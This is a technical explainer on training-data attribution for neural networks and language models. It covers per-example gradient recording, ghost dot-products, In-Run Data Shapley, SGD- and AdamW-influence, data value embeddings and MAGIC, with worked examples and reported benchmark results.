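Keeping separate statistics for each source works well if the source of each new input is known, but the same approach can't work for classes because the model has to predict the class of a new image.

Batches can stay mixed if each neuron is assigned to a class. In the networks Loverich describes, every neuron in the learned layers belongs to one class. For each training image, the learning rule strengthens connections into active neurons of the correct class and weakens connections into active neurons of the highest-scoring wrong class. If the network already classifies the image correctly by a sufficient margin, the image changes no connections. An auditor can therefore rule out many direct contributions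 without computing gradients.

Single-class batches link updates to classes less cleanly than the design suggests. A picture of a dog that the network nearly mistakes for a cat changes the cat neurons as well as the dog neurons. Each neuron also receives inputs from neurons of every class in the layer below, so the cat neurons depend on features learned from other animals. Training uses a variant of the Lion optimizer, so a batch's update can't be divided into separate shares for each image.

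Networks of this kind reached accuracies of about 98.2 per cent on MNIST, with 15 million weights, and 80.7 per cent on CIFAR-10, with 56 million. Loverich gives no results for the same networks without class assignments, so these figures don't show how much the separation lowers accuracy.

Gradient routing passes every example through the whole network and computes gradients as usual, then masks them so that each data source can change only certain weights. If only one source can change a weight, an auditor can attribute every change in that weight to that source. The size of each change still depends on the rest of the network, which other sources have trained.

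This can be misleading, as a small example shows. Suppose a model predicts a + b for every input, using the squared-error loss from before. Source A has the target 1 and can change only a, while source B has the target −1 and can change only b. Both weights start at zero. With a learning rate of 0.1, each joint step raises a by 0.1 and lowers b by 0.1. After 100 steps, a is 10 and b is −10, and the prediction is still 0. If the sources shared one weight, as in an ordinary model, their updates would have cancelled at every step. Routing makes the conflict visible, but deleting b leaves a model that predicts 10, whereas a model trained on source A alone would predict 1. Real sources rarely contradict each other so completely, but the weights reserved for one source can still compensate for another.

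Separately trained experts avoid this problem because each is trained on only one source. A source can be removed by deleting its expert, which leaves the others unchanged. But no expert learns from the other sources, which matters most when a source is too small to train a good model by itself.

A classifier trained only on trucks can reduce its loss almost to zero by predicting "truck" every time, so it never learns what distinguishes a truck from a car. *FedCC* (2026) tested a remedy in federated learning, with one CIFAR-10 class per client. Existing methods reached at most 12.7 per cent accuracy, close to random guessing. Letting the clients' models label unfamiliar images "unknown" raised accuracy to 67.3 per cent. The method also trains the models on one another's predictions, so the higher accuracy was achieved without keeping the classes strictly separate.

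## Can each example's contribution be recorded while batches stay mixed?

A training program can record what each class contributed without building single-class batches. It draws an ordinary mixed batch, sorts the examples by class and computes each class's gradient separately, at the same weights. It saves these gradients, adds them up and makes one ordinary update. If G_c is the sum of the per-example gradients in class c, the update is

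θ ← θ − (η/B) Σ_c G_c

This equals the usual formula, because the sum over classes still includes every example exactly once. Class c's share of the update is −(η/B)·G_c.

In the four-example batch with gradients −3, +2, −2 and +1, suppose examples 1 and 3 belong to class A and examples 2 and 4 to class B. The class sums are −5 and +3, so the classes' shares of the update are +0.125 and −0.075, which add up to the same 0.05 change in the weight as before. The network never takes a step on one class alone, so it doesn't alternate between fitting one class and fitting the other.

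A micro-batch is a group of examples within a batch that the program processes separately. *Enabling Large Batch Size Training for DNN Models Beyond the Memory Limit* (2021) splits batches this way to save memory. It shows that adding up the micro-batches' average gradients doesn't give the gradient of the whole batch, and it corrects this by rescaling the losses first. The same mistake is easy to make with classes, because they rarely have equal numbers of examples in a batch. If class A contained examples 1, 3 and 4 and class B only example 2, the average gradients for the classes would be −4/3 and +2. Their mean is +1/3, which has the opposite sign to the correct average of −0.5. Dividing each class's gradient sum by the size of the whole batch avoids this mistake.

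Batch normalization complicates the method because, if each class passes through the network separately, the layer computes its statistics on one class, which causes the same failure as single-class batches. The program can instead pass the whole batch through together and separate the classes only when it computes the weight gradients. This leaves learning unchanged, but the gradient recorded for trucks includes the trucks' effect on the losses of other images. Recording also leaves learning unchanged with AdamW, because the optimizer receives the same averaged gradient, but dividing its update among the classes requires a convention such as frozen scaling.

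*A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance* (Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi, 2022) also computes a separate gradient for each class and combines them in one update. It divides each class's gradient by its length before adding them, to help the network learn rare classes. This division deliberately changes what the network learns, so a program that only keeps records would leave it out.

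Their analysis suggests one use for such records. In training on the full dataset with two classes, a small step lowers a class's loss only if

1 + C·cos α > 0

where C is the length of the other class's gradient divided by the length of its own, and α is the angle between the two. If the common class's gradient is 60 times as long, the rare class's loss rises as soon as the angle is about one degree more than a right angle. In an experiment with 60 times as many examples of one class as of the other, the network at first learned only the common class. An auditor with both class gradients could see this conflict at every step. In small batches, however, a rare class has few examples, so its recorded gradient is noisy and the auditor would have to add up many steps.

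As with single-class batches, a program that needs only class totals can keep one running sum per class. If training runs on several chips, each chip can keep its own sums, and the program can add them together at the end.

The method is less useful when there are many classes. A random batch of 128 images from 1,000 equally common classes contains about 120 different classes, so a record by class is almost a record by image.

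### What backpropagation already computes

Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, keeps examples separate until its last operation in each layer. That operation is the matrix multiplication ΔᵀX described earlier, which sums the examples' contributions to the gradient. X holds the layer's inputs and Δ holds the gradients at its outputs, with one row per example.

Just before that multiplication, the computer's memory holds both factors of every per-example gradient, δ_i and x_i. Goodfellow (2015), in *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations*, uses them to calculate the length of each example's gradient without building the gradient itself. The entries of δ ⊗ x are the products δ_k·x_l, so the sum of their squares is

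‖δ ⊗ x‖² = (Σ δ_k²)(Σ x_l²) = ‖δ‖²‖x‖²

If an example has the input (1, 2) and the output gradient (1, −1) at a layer, their squared lengths are 5 and 2, and the product is 10. The layer's gradient for that example has the entries 1, 2, −1 and −2, whose squares also add up to 10. Adding the squared lengths of the gradients for all the layers gives the squared length of the example's whole gradient.

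For a layer with 800 inputs and 800 outputs, computing one example's full gradient takes 640,000 multiplications, while the shortcut takes about 1,600. Goodfellow estimates that the alternative, running backpropagation again for each example separately, roughly doubles the number of operations, but it slows training by much more because it loses the speed of batch processing.

The shortcut works only if each example's loss doesn't depend on the other examples in the batch, which rules out batch normalization and contrastive losses. The loss must also depend on the weights only through the layers' outputs, so a penalty on the size of the weights has to be handled separately.

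Goodfellow wanted the lengths so that training could sample examples with large gradients more often. He also noted that a program could rescale the rows of Δ and repeat the final multiplication. Differentially private training needs this rescaling because it shortens, or clips, every per-example gradient whose length exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 1, the example above has a gradient of length √10, or about 3.16, so the program multiplies its row of Δ by 0.316. One matrix multiplication then gives the sum of the clipped gradients.

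Privacy researchers call this technique ghost clipping, because the individual gradients never exist in memory. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) credits it to a 2021 paper by Lee and Kifer, and adapts it to find out which training texts helped a language model.

### The ghost dot-product

The length of an example's gradient measures how strongly the example affected an update, but an auditor usually wants to know what the example helped the model do. One way to find out is to compare its gradient with the gradient on a validation example, which is kept out of training and used to test the model.

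If the weights move by a small amount d, the validation loss changes by approximately g_val · d, where g_val is its gradient. With plain SGD, training example i moves the weights by −(η/B)·g_i, so it lowers the validation loss by approximately (η/B)·g_val · g_i. The dot product is positive if the example's loss and the validation loss fall with similar changes to the weights, and negative if they fall with opposite ones.

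For a linear layer, the dot product of two per-example gradients is

(δ₁ ⊗ x₁) · (δ₂ ⊗ x₂) = Σ_k Σ_l δ₁ₖ x₁ₗ δ₂ₖ x₂ₗ = (x₁ · x₂)(δ₁ · δ₂)

This is the ghost dot-product. It needs only two short dot products and uses numbers that backpropagation has already computed. Suppose the inputs are (1, 2) and (2, 1), and the output gradients are (1, −1) and (2, 0). The dot products are 4 and 2, which multiply to 8. The long way gives the same result:

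| | Row 1 of the gradient | Row 2 of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 1, 2 | −1, −2 |
| Example 2 | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Product of the entries | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |

To compare whole gradients, the program adds up the results for all the layers.

Wang and colleagues run the validation text through the network with the training batch, so a single backward pass supplies the factors for both. They compute the weight update from the training rows alone, so the validation text doesn't affect what the model learns.

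Each token in a text contributes one outer product, so the dot product between two texts' gradients is a sum over every pair of tokens, one from each text. For texts of T tokens, the shortcut saves memory only if 2T² is less than the number of weights in the layer. With 1,024 tokens, 2T² is about 2.1 million. In the language model GPT-2 small, the shortcut therefore takes more memory than building the full gradients for layers of 768 × 768 weights (about 0.6 million), but less for layers of 768 × 3,072 (about 2.4 million). The *dattri-LLM* library automatically makes a similar choice for each layer, based on the estimated amount of arithmetic.

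### Dividing a fall in the loss among examples

Wang and colleagues use these dot products in In-Run Data Shapley, a method that estimates how much each training example lowered the loss on a chosen validation example during one training run. Older Shapley methods retrain the model on many subsets of the data, which takes far too much computation for a language model. They also measure an example's average value over many possible models, which can differ from its contribution to the model a developer actually built.

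The 2024 paper is inconsistent about signs. It defines a step's value as the new loss minus the old, which is negative when the model improves, but later treats texts with negative values as harmful. Here, credit means a reduction in the loss, so a positive score is good. Example i's first-order credit for one step is then

(η/B) · g_val · g_i

and its total credit is the sum over all the steps that used it. This matches the ideal form of an earlier method called TracIn.

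The first-order formula treats the validation loss as a straight line over the length of a step. The second-order formula allows for its curvature:

(η/B) · g_val · g_i − ½(η/B)² · g_iᵀ H_val Σ_j g_j

H_val is the matrix of second derivatives of the validation loss, and j runs over the batch. The new term depends on the other examples. If a batch contains several copies of a text, their combined step goes further in the same direction and usually lowers the validation loss less per copy, so each copy gets less credit. The Shapley value splits each interaction's effect equally between the two examples involved.

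We can check both formulas on the one-weight model, where w moves from 2 to 2.05. Suppose the validation example has input 1 and target 3. The gradient of its loss at w = 2 is −1, and the second derivative is 1.

| Training example | Gradient | First-order credit | Second-order credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | +0.075 | +0.073125 |
| 2 | +2 | −0.050 | −0.048750 |
| 3 | −2 | +0.050 | +0.048750 |
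| 4 | +1 | −0.025 | −0.024375 |
| Total | −2 | +0.050 | +0.048750 |

The validation loss falls from 0.5 to 0.45125, a reduction of 0.04875. The second-order credits sum to exactly this reduction because the loss is quadratic, while the first-order credits sum to slightly more.

The second-order formula uses the matrix H_val only through H_val Σ_j g_j, a single vector that is the same for every example in the batch. A second backward pass is therefore enough to calculate all the interaction terms without forming the huge matrix itself.

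### Speed and accuracy on GPT-2

Wang and colleagues tested the method by training GPT-2 small on the Pile, a large public collection of text from sources such as websites, scientific papers and computer code. They removed the copyrighted material from the collection and used batches of 16 texts with 1,024 tokens each. A full run took about four days on one A100 graphics processor.

Computing first-order credit took barely longer than ordinary training. Second-order credit roughly doubled the running time because it required an extra backward pass. Both were more than 30 times faster than a direct implementation that computed every per-example gradient.

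The researchers then checked the formulas against the actual change in loss for random subsets of a batch. After they discarded the most extreme fifth of the results, the average relative errors were below these limits:

| Learning rate | First order | Second order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5% | 2% |
| 0.0001 | 10% | 4% |

The formulas should be more accurate for smaller steps, but a smaller step also changes the loss less, so numerical errors become a larger percentage of that change.

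These figures come from hypothetical SGD steps, but the model was trained with AdamW and gradient clipping. The test therefore shows that the approximation works for SGD, but not that the credits add up to the improvement in the actual run.

### Finding the source of a rewritten text

An auditor might use such scores to find the training text behind a passage that no longer resembles it. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4, a larger language model, to write increasingly different versions of three training texts. They then ranked about 320,000 training texts by credit, with these versions as the validation texts. The table gives the average rank of the original text, where 1 is best.

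| Validation text | First order | Second order | Influence function | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the original | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavier paraphrase | 32.3 | 32 | 39.3 | 1.6 |
| Different text on a similar topic | 145.6 | 141.6 | 292 | 20,917.3 |

The influence function uses the finished model to estimate how its loss would change if a given training text had been left out. BM25, a search formula based on shared words, found heavily paraphrased originals more reliably than any of the gradient methods. It failed only when the new text had a similar topic but different wording. In one such case, the original described a Malaysian band that mixed traditional and alternative music, and the new text was a story about a violinist who tries jazz.

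Wang and colleagues argue that the owners of training texts may deserve payment even for output that looks nothing like their work. The original ranked about 142nd out of 320,000, so its gradient was unusually well aligned with the new story's. But 141 other texts scored higher on average, and the test used only three originals and didn't check whether the model would have done any worse without them.

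Another test measured how well each method found texts from the same source as the validation text. In-Run Data Shapley did better than BM25 on computer code and scientific papers. BM25 did much better on legal texts, where its proportion of correct results was 72.6 times what random selection would give, compared with 16.9 times for the second-order method. A word search such as BM25 is therefore a sensible first choice when the only aim is to find similar texts.

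### When a text appears and whether it helps

Credit also depends on when the model sees a text. Wang and colleagues tracked how much credit each data source received for a passage of mathematics over the first 10,000 steps. Scientific papers received far more than their share of the data would suggest. Credit for general web pages was positive at the very start, then turned negative and eventually settled near zero. The researchers suggest that such pages teach the basic grammar and common knowledge the model needs first.

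The average credit per text shrank for every source as training went on, because the loss was falling more slowly. A text that appears late therefore tends to receive less credit than it would have early on. The scores are still a fair description of the run, but a publisher paid according to them could lose money because the random batch order happened to place its texts late.

In a third experiment, the researchers used the scores to clean the data. They trained a model for 20,000 steps on part of a 10-billion-token sample and calculated each text's credit for lowering the loss on the Pile's validation set. About 16 per cent of the texts had negative second-order credit. When the researchers removed the negatively scored texts and trained again, the model reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25 per cent fewer steps. Using the influence function to choose which texts to remove helped slightly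 less.

This is good evidence that the scores contain useful information about groups of texts, but weaker evidence about any single text, because 20,000 batches of 16 contain only 320,000 texts, so most scores came from a single appearance. Some of the low-scoring texts were clearly noisy, but others may just have differed from the validation set, so a negative score doesn't necessarily mean bad writing.

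The auditor has to choose the validation texts before training starts, because the program computes the scores during the run. Scores for several texts add up, so one combined gradient is enough for an overall score. Separate scores require a separate comparison for each text. To answer a question that comes up only after training, the developer needs saved copies of the model or a record of the gradients.

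### Extending the method to AdamW

In the version for Adam by Ding and colleagues, each example's credit is the dot product of the validation gradient with the step that Adam would take. Their linear approximation of Adam's scaling, mentioned earlier, keeps the ghost dot-product usable:

1/(√v_new + ε) ≈ 1/A − (v_new − v_old)/(2A³), with A = √v_old + ε

In the earlier example, where a gradient of 3 raised v from 1 to 1.4, the exact scaling is 0.845 and the approximation gives 0.8. A large enough gradient makes the approximate scaling negative, which would reverse the sign of the credit. This happens when the gradient is more than about 6.4 times √v_old with β₂ at 0.95, or about 45 times √v_old with β₂ at 0.999.

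Such cases may be rare in practice, because the approximate scores had a correlation of 0.98 with those from the full formula. The method was also fast when Ding and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 small with batches of 16 texts:

| Method | Texts per second | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AdamW training | 92.41 | 5,179.0 MB |
| Training with ghost dot-products | 87.85 | 5,179.6 MB |
| Training with a separate gradient for each text | 25.58 | 12,965.0 MB |

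Recording each example's contribution reduced training speed by only 5 per cent. The direct method was 3.6 times slower than ordinary training, a much smaller slowdown than in the 2024 experiment. The often-quoted factor of 30 is therefore partly due to the inefficient implementation of the direct method in that experiment.

The size of the SGD formula's error under Adam is less clear. When Ding and colleagues compared each score with the loss change from a real Adam step, the correlation was 0.999 for their formula and 0.84 for the SGD formula. They report 0.74 for the SGD formula in their introduction and 0.11 in their abstract, and the 0.11 seems to come from comparing separate training runs.

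They also estimated Shapley values by retraining with SGD and with Adam, and the two sets of values had a correlation of only 0.06. They conclude that a text's value depends on the optimizer. That is plausible, but they don't report the correlation between two Adam runs with different random seeds. Lee and colleagues found little agreement between runs that differed only in their seeds, so chance could account for much of the difference between the SGD and Adam values.

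Ding and colleagues also repeated the rewriting test on a smaller model with about 1,000 training texts. For paraphrases, the original's average rank was 6.6 with the Adam formula and 150 with the SGD formula. In the 2024 test, the SGD formula had ranked the originals of paraphrases first among 320,000 texts. The differences in models and data alone don't explain such a large gap. Someone would have to test both formulas on the same run to settle the matter.

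### Storing gradients for later questions

Scores take up little space. A run of 500,000 steps with 16 texts per step produces 8 million scores per validation text, or 32 MB at four bytes per score. But the scores cover only the validation texts that the auditor chose before training.

To answer new questions, the program could save the two factors of every per-example gradient. For a layer with d_in inputs and d_out outputs, this takes B(d_in + d_out) numbers per step, while the full update takes d_in·d_out. The two are equal when

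B = d_in·d_out / (d_in + d_out)

For an 800 × 800 layer, the factors take less storage than the update when the batch has fewer than 400 examples, even though they also preserve each example's contribution.

Language models reach the limit much sooner because every token counts as a row. The last row of the table assumes a layer of 4,096 × 4,096 weights and the batch size used in DeepSeek's Flash run.

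| Layer | Rows in the batch | Numbers in the factors | Numbers in the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 × 800 | 128 images | 204,800 | 640,000 |
| 800 × 800 | 400 images | 640,000 | 640,000 |
| 768 × 768 | 16,384 tokens | 25 million | 590,000 |
| 4,096 × 4,096 | 75.5 million tokens | 618 billion | 17 million |

At two bytes per number, storing the factors in the last row would take about 1.2 terabytes for one layer and one step. Storing them for that layer over 420,000 steps would take about 520 petabytes.

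*dattri-LLM* can compress the record by multiplying both factors by random matrices, which shortens each factor to, for example, 64 numbers. Adding up the outer products of a text's shortened factors gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers per layer, however long the text is. These random projections approximately preserve dot products, so an auditor can still compare the compressed gradients with those of a new question. For the 4,096 × 4,096 layer, the record of the whole run would shrink from 520 petabytes to about 64 terabytes. Storing that much is feasible for one layer, but a large model has hundreds of layers.

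*dattri-LLM* attaches to an existing training program, so the software no longer has to be specially built for each one. It captures the factors during each backward pass, including when training is spread over several processors, and can save them to disk for later use.

Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset, is an easier case. *Traceprop* (2026) records compressed per-example gradients during LoRA fine-tuning, which freezes the original weights and trains only small added matrices. It computes the gradients from a single backward pass over a mixed batch. Before compression, their directions matched, to six decimal places, those of gradients computed one example at a time. The record covers only the fine-tuning data, so it can't trace anything the model learned earlier to its source.

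### Per-example gradients at large scale

Developers can process gradients individually in a model with a billion weights. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model of that size that Google trained from the start with differential privacy, which required clipping the gradient of each 1,024-token sequence separately. Each of the 2,048 chips processed four sequences in parallel and repeated this 64 times before every update, so an update could include up to 524,288 sequences. The expected batch size was 517,989 sequences, or about 530 million tokens, and training lasted 100,000 steps.

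Clipping is probably why each chip handled only four sequences at once. At four bytes per number, four separate gradients for a billion weights take 16 GB. The report doesn't compare the speed with that of ordinary training, so it gives no direct measure of how much per-example processing slows it down. The model's test scores were about the same as those of a similar-sized model from about five years earlier, but the clipping and added noise can explain that even if keeping gradients separate had no effect. The huge batches were also used to offset the noise, and attribution doesn't need them.

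Recording each example's contribution is also harder when training uses many chips, because each chip normally adds up its own examples' gradients before exchanging the result with the others, which removes the differences between examples. *ZEMA* (2026), which describes an optimizer that measures how widely per-example gradients vary, points out that AdamW needs only the combined gradient, which every chip already has. Measuring the variation directly would require three sequential rounds of communication per step and would split one large matrix multiplication into a separate one for each example.

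Attribution scores need much less communication, because each chip can score its own examples and send only the results. But every chip needs the validation text's factors. If each chip computes them itself, one validation text adds about 6 per cent to the computation for a batch of 16 and 25 per cent for a group of four. Storing the factors from the first of the 64 groups and reusing them for the rest would reduce the average computation per group, but would take some memory.

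## Does an example's share of the updates show its effect on the finished model?

Even a complete record of each example's share of the updates doesn't show an example's effect on the finished model, because later steps can undo, preserve or amplify the change it made to the weights. Those later changes count toward other examples' shares.

Suppose an example raises a single weight w by 1. Each later batch has the loss ½(w − a)², where a can vary from batch to batch, so the curvature is always 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step moves w a tenth of the way towards that batch's a. If the same steps run without the example, the two runs start 1 apart and each step closes a tenth of the gap:

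| Later steps | Gap between the two runs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.349 |
| 25 | 0.072 |
| 50 | 0.005 |

After 50 steps, only 0.5 per cent of the first example's push remains, but the example's summed updates still come to the full +1. Later examples cancelled the other 0.995 by lowering w more than they would have without the first example, and this extra reduction is counted in their shares.

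### Removing one example and replaying the run

Trajectory-specific leave-one-out measures the effect directly. An auditor removes one example from one step, replays the rest of the run with the same batches and random choices, and compares the final models. If θ_T are the original final weights and θ'_T the replayed ones, the effect on a validation example is

ℓ(θ'_T, z_val) − ℓ(θ_T, z_val)

where ℓ is the loss. A positive result means that the removal raised the loss, so the example had helped. The batch with the missing example keeps its original divisor B, as in the calculation of shares.

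Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019) introduced the idea in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* to find harmful training examples for people to inspect and delete. Their definition leaves the example out of every step that used it. The two definitions are equivalent when a run uses each example only once, as many language model runs do.

The replay must keep the original order because an example's effect can depend on when it appears in training. An ordinary influence function, which is evaluated only on the finished model, gives two identical training texts the same score even if one appeared at the start of training and the other at the end.

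### SGD-influence

Replaying a run for every example would take far too much computation, so Hara and colleagues estimate the result. Let d_t be the gap between the replayed and original weights at step t. If the example was used at step s, the original run included its push of −(η/B)·g and the replay didn't. Just after that step, the gap is therefore

d_{s+1} = (η/B)·g

At each later step, both runs use the same batch but compute its gradient at slightly different weights. The two gradients differ by approximately H_t d_t, where H_t is the matrix of second derivatives of the batch's average loss. With plain SGD, the next gap is

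d_{t+1} ≈ d_t − ηH_t d_t = (I − ηH_t) d_t

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Repeating this until the end of training gives

d_T ≈ (I − ηH_{T−1}) ··· (I − ηH_{s+1}) · (η/B)·g

This estimate is usually called SGD-influence. Its dot product with the validation gradient at the final weights predicts the change in the validation loss.

Without the factors in brackets, the estimate would be the example's share with the sign reversed. In the one-weight example, each factor is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. If the curvature were zero, each factor would be 1 and the push would keep its full size. If the curvature were −1, each factor would be 1.1, and after 50 steps the gap would be 117 times its original size. A network has many directions with different curvatures, so one push can shrink in some directions and grow in others.

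The program computes the scores backwards from the last training step. It takes the dot product of the validation gradient with (η/B)·g for each example in the last batch, multiplies the gradient by (I − ηH), and repeats the process with the result for the previous step. One backward pass scores every training example for one validation example without forming the matrix H.

Hara and colleagues save the weights at every step for this pass, which takes as much storage as saving every update. For neural networks, their bound on the error grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps, even if longer runs use a smaller learning rate. The bound is therefore of little use for a long run, and the only way to find out how accurate the estimates are is to remove examples and retrain.

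### Data Value Embedding

Wang, Song and colleagues, who developed In-Run Data Shapley, later found a way to avoid a backward pass for each question. In *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024), they store the estimated gap d_T for each training example as a vector called its data value embedding. An auditor scores the example for a new text by taking the dot product of this vector with the text's gradient on the finished model. The auditor can choose the text after training, unlike with In-Run Data Shapley.

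To compute the embeddings, the program approximates H_t using the per-example gradients of each batch. The embedding of an example used at step s, with gradient g_s, is then

E_s = (η/B) · [g_s − Σ (g · g_s) E]

where the sum runs over every example in every later batch, and g and E are that later example's gradient and embedding. Later examples with similar gradients therefore reduce the effect of earlier ones. An early text about quantum computing, for instance, loses much of its effect if many similar texts follow, but keeps more of it if few do.

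The method saves compressed gradients during training and works through them from the last step to the first. For Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million weights trained on 1 per cent of the Pile, the embeddings took up 171 GB. The program computed them at about 668 examples per second, compared with 42 for an efficient influence function, which must recompute every training gradient on the finished model.

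Wang and colleagues compared the scores with the real effects of removing examples when training a small network on MNIST with SGD. The scores agreed closely with the real effects, whether they removed an example from the last epoch or from all epochs. The influence function agreed only weakly with the real effects.

### When in training do data matter most?

In the Pythia run, the average effect of a batch on the finished model was very high for a short time at the start of training, stayed low for much longer, and then rose gradually until the end.

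Wang and colleagues attribute the early peak to the large gradients at the start of training. Later gradients are much smaller, so they never fully undo those first changes. The large early updates that distorted Pfahler and Morik's lists of images may therefore have had a lasting effect. Texts from the middle of the run lose more of their effect because many similar texts follow them, while few texts follow those near the end.

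The researchers divided each batch's score by its learning rate before plotting the curve. Many runs use small learning rates at the start and end, and in those runs the first and last batches have less effect than the curve shows. The scores also approximate Adam with the SGD formula, so the shape of the curve is better supported than the size of any individual score.

A separate experiment by Wang and colleagues supports the general pattern. They selected training batches whose gradients resembled those of validation texts. Selecting batches only during the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked almost as well as selecting them throughout. Selecting only during the first 2,000 steps, less than 4 per cent of training, gave about half the benefit.

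Even a training text identical to the test text can get a low score if it appears during the low-effect phase. The researchers trained GPT-2 for three epochs on Wikipedia articles and used one of the training texts, about a military video game, as the test text. After the first epoch, a text about the history of war scored highest, because the identical text had appeared in the low-effect phase. After the second and third epochs, the identical text ranked first.

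### Errors in the estimates

Deng and colleagues compared estimates with real removals to find out where the errors come from. They distinguish three types:

- **Mismatch with the run.** A formula can assume the wrong batches, data order, learning rates or optimizer. Replaying the training log fixes all of these except the optimizer, because the program can use the recorded batch and learning rate at every step.
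- **Approximation.** The formulas assume that a small change in the weights has a proportional effect on later gradients.
- **Hardware.** Rounding and small variations between runs on a graphics processor also affect real retraining. These errors were relatively small.

Deng and colleagues correct the optimizer mismatch with AdamW-influence, the method mentioned earlier, which tracks AdamW's two running averages as well as the weights. It needs about three times as much computation and working memory as SGD-influence. For the language models, they tracked only ten small random subsets of the weights and averaged the results.

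They then removed individual examples from AdamW runs, 200 for each MNIST network and 50 for each language model. The table gives the rank correlation between the estimated and real effects, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. The last column converts the AdamW-influence correlation into the chance of putting two random examples in the right order, assuming roughly bell-shaped distributions.

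| Model | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.480 | 0.842 | 83% |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.330 | 0.665 | 74% |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.156 | 0.276 | 59% |
| MNIST image network | 10⁻⁵ | 0.526 | 0.791 | 80% |
| MNIST image network | 10⁻³ | 0.015 | 0.090 | 53% |

Matching the influence estimate to the training optimizer helps. When Deng and colleagues trained the MNIST image network with SGD at a learning rate of 10⁻³, the advantage reversed, with correlations of 0.808 for SGD-influence and 0.036 for AdamW-influence.

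However, a score can improve greatly in relative terms and still be useless. In the last row, the correlation rose sixfold, but the better score would still rank examples little better than chance. At a learning rate of 10⁻², the correlation was lower still, at 0.048. Even for GPT-2 at its lowest learning rate, the score would put about one pair in six in the wrong order. A high score in that setting is a good reason to replay the run without the example, but it doesn't prove the example's effect. Rank correlation also doesn't measure whether the predicted size of the effect is right.

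These runs were short: about 48 steps for GPT-2, 64 for Llama and 78 for MNIST. AdamW moves a weight by at most about the learning rate per step, so at 10⁻⁵ no weight in the MNIST network moved by much more than 0.0008. The estimates were therefore most accurate when the model changed very little. Doubling GPT-2's training text at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ reduced the correlation from 0.672 to 0.327. A production run of hundreds of thousands of steps is far outside the range of these tests.

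Scores for examples used near the end of training were much more reliable at all three learning rates the researchers tracked, because the errors had fewer steps to accumulate. They also derived a formula that predicts which examples have the largest errors in their estimated weight changes. On the MNIST networks, its predictions had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.89 with the real errors, so an auditor could use it to find scores that need checking.

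### MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) introduced MAGIC, which calculates the exact derivative that the other methods approximate. Lee and colleagues used it with AdamW and Muon.

The program starts with the gradient of the test loss at the final weights and works backwards. At each step, it calculates how much a small change in the coefficient of each example in the batch would change the test loss, then carries the gradient back through the optimizer to the previous step. An example's score is the sum of these values over all the steps that used it. To save storage, the program keeps only a few copies of the training state and recomputes the rest as needed.

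For plain SGD, this gives the same result as the product of (I − ηH) factors with exact second derivatives.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested the scores by removing random sets of training examples and retraining with everything else unchanged. With 1 per cent of the data removed, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96 for a small image network on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for the best existing method. It was 0.97 for instruction fine-tuning of Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, where existing methods did no better than chance. The predictions became less accurate as the share of data removed rose to 20 per cent.

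These figures can't be compared directly with those for AdamW-influence, because one test removed groups of examples and the other removed single examples. But both methods assume that effects are proportional to the change in the coefficients, so this assumption alone may not explain AdamW-influence's large errors. AdamW-influence also approximates the second derivatives, and Deng and colleagues count the resulting error together with the error from assuming proportional effects. Running both methods on the same model would show which source of error matters more.

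MAGIC's main drawback is that each test example takes about three to five times as much computation as training the model. An auditor with 1,000 test examples would need the equivalent of 3,000 to 5,000 training runs.

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce this computation by combining test examples. Differentiation is linear, so one backward pass can give the scores for a weighted sum of many test losses. The method estimates each test example's scores from a small number of these passes. The table shows the accuracy for 500 test examples after 1 per cent of the training data is removed at random.

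| Backward passes | CIFAR-10 | Fine-tuning on short stories |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (full MAGIC) | 0.91 | 0.995 |

Cutting the number of passes to a fifth roughly halved the accuracy. A second version of the method came much closer to the full set of scores overall, but it predicted the effects of removing examples less well because a few test examples with large scores dominated its measure of error. An auditor needs to know whether a method is designed to match the full scores or to predict the effects of removal.

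MAGIC also often requires changes to make training smooth enough. As a workaround, Ilyas and Engstrom suggest training normally for a few hundred steps and treating the result as the starting point. MAGIC then doesn't score examples for their use in those steps, although the Pythia results suggest that the opening phase of training can have an unusually large effect.

### Attribution while a model learns arithmetic

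Fine-tuning is an easier test than training from scratch because the model already has most of its abilities. Lee and colleagues tested MAGIC on small language models, with 86 million and 152 million weights, as they learned arithmetic. Half the training text came from the web, and half was arithmetic in four forms: worked examples, simple facts, explanations in words and short computer programs. The models trained on problems that required multiplying and then adding, and were tested on 200 problems that required adding and then multiplying.

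MAGIC failed over the full run of the smaller model. The gradient carried backwards grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent per step. Over 30,518 steps, growth of 0.4 per cent multiplies a number by about 10⁵³, which is too large for the usual 32-bit number format. Nearly 45 per cent of the text blocks had no finite score. Limiting the size of the gradient fixed the overflow, but the scores then correlated only weakly with the effects of real removals, at 0.17 and 0.22 in two runs. With 12 removals per run, neither result was distinguishable from chance.

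Shorter periods worked much better. For the larger model, Lee and colleagues scored only the 100 steps after each of four checkpoints:

| Stage at the checkpoint | Test problems solved |
|---|---|
| Before the skill | 0 of 200 |
| Skill appearing | 17 of 200 |
| Skill forming | 89 of 200 |
| Skill present | 174 of 200 |

The correlation was at least 0.99 in three of the periods and 0.86 when the skill was just appearing. In one test on the smaller model, extending the period to 400 steps reduced the correlation to −0.08, although that test also used smaller batches.

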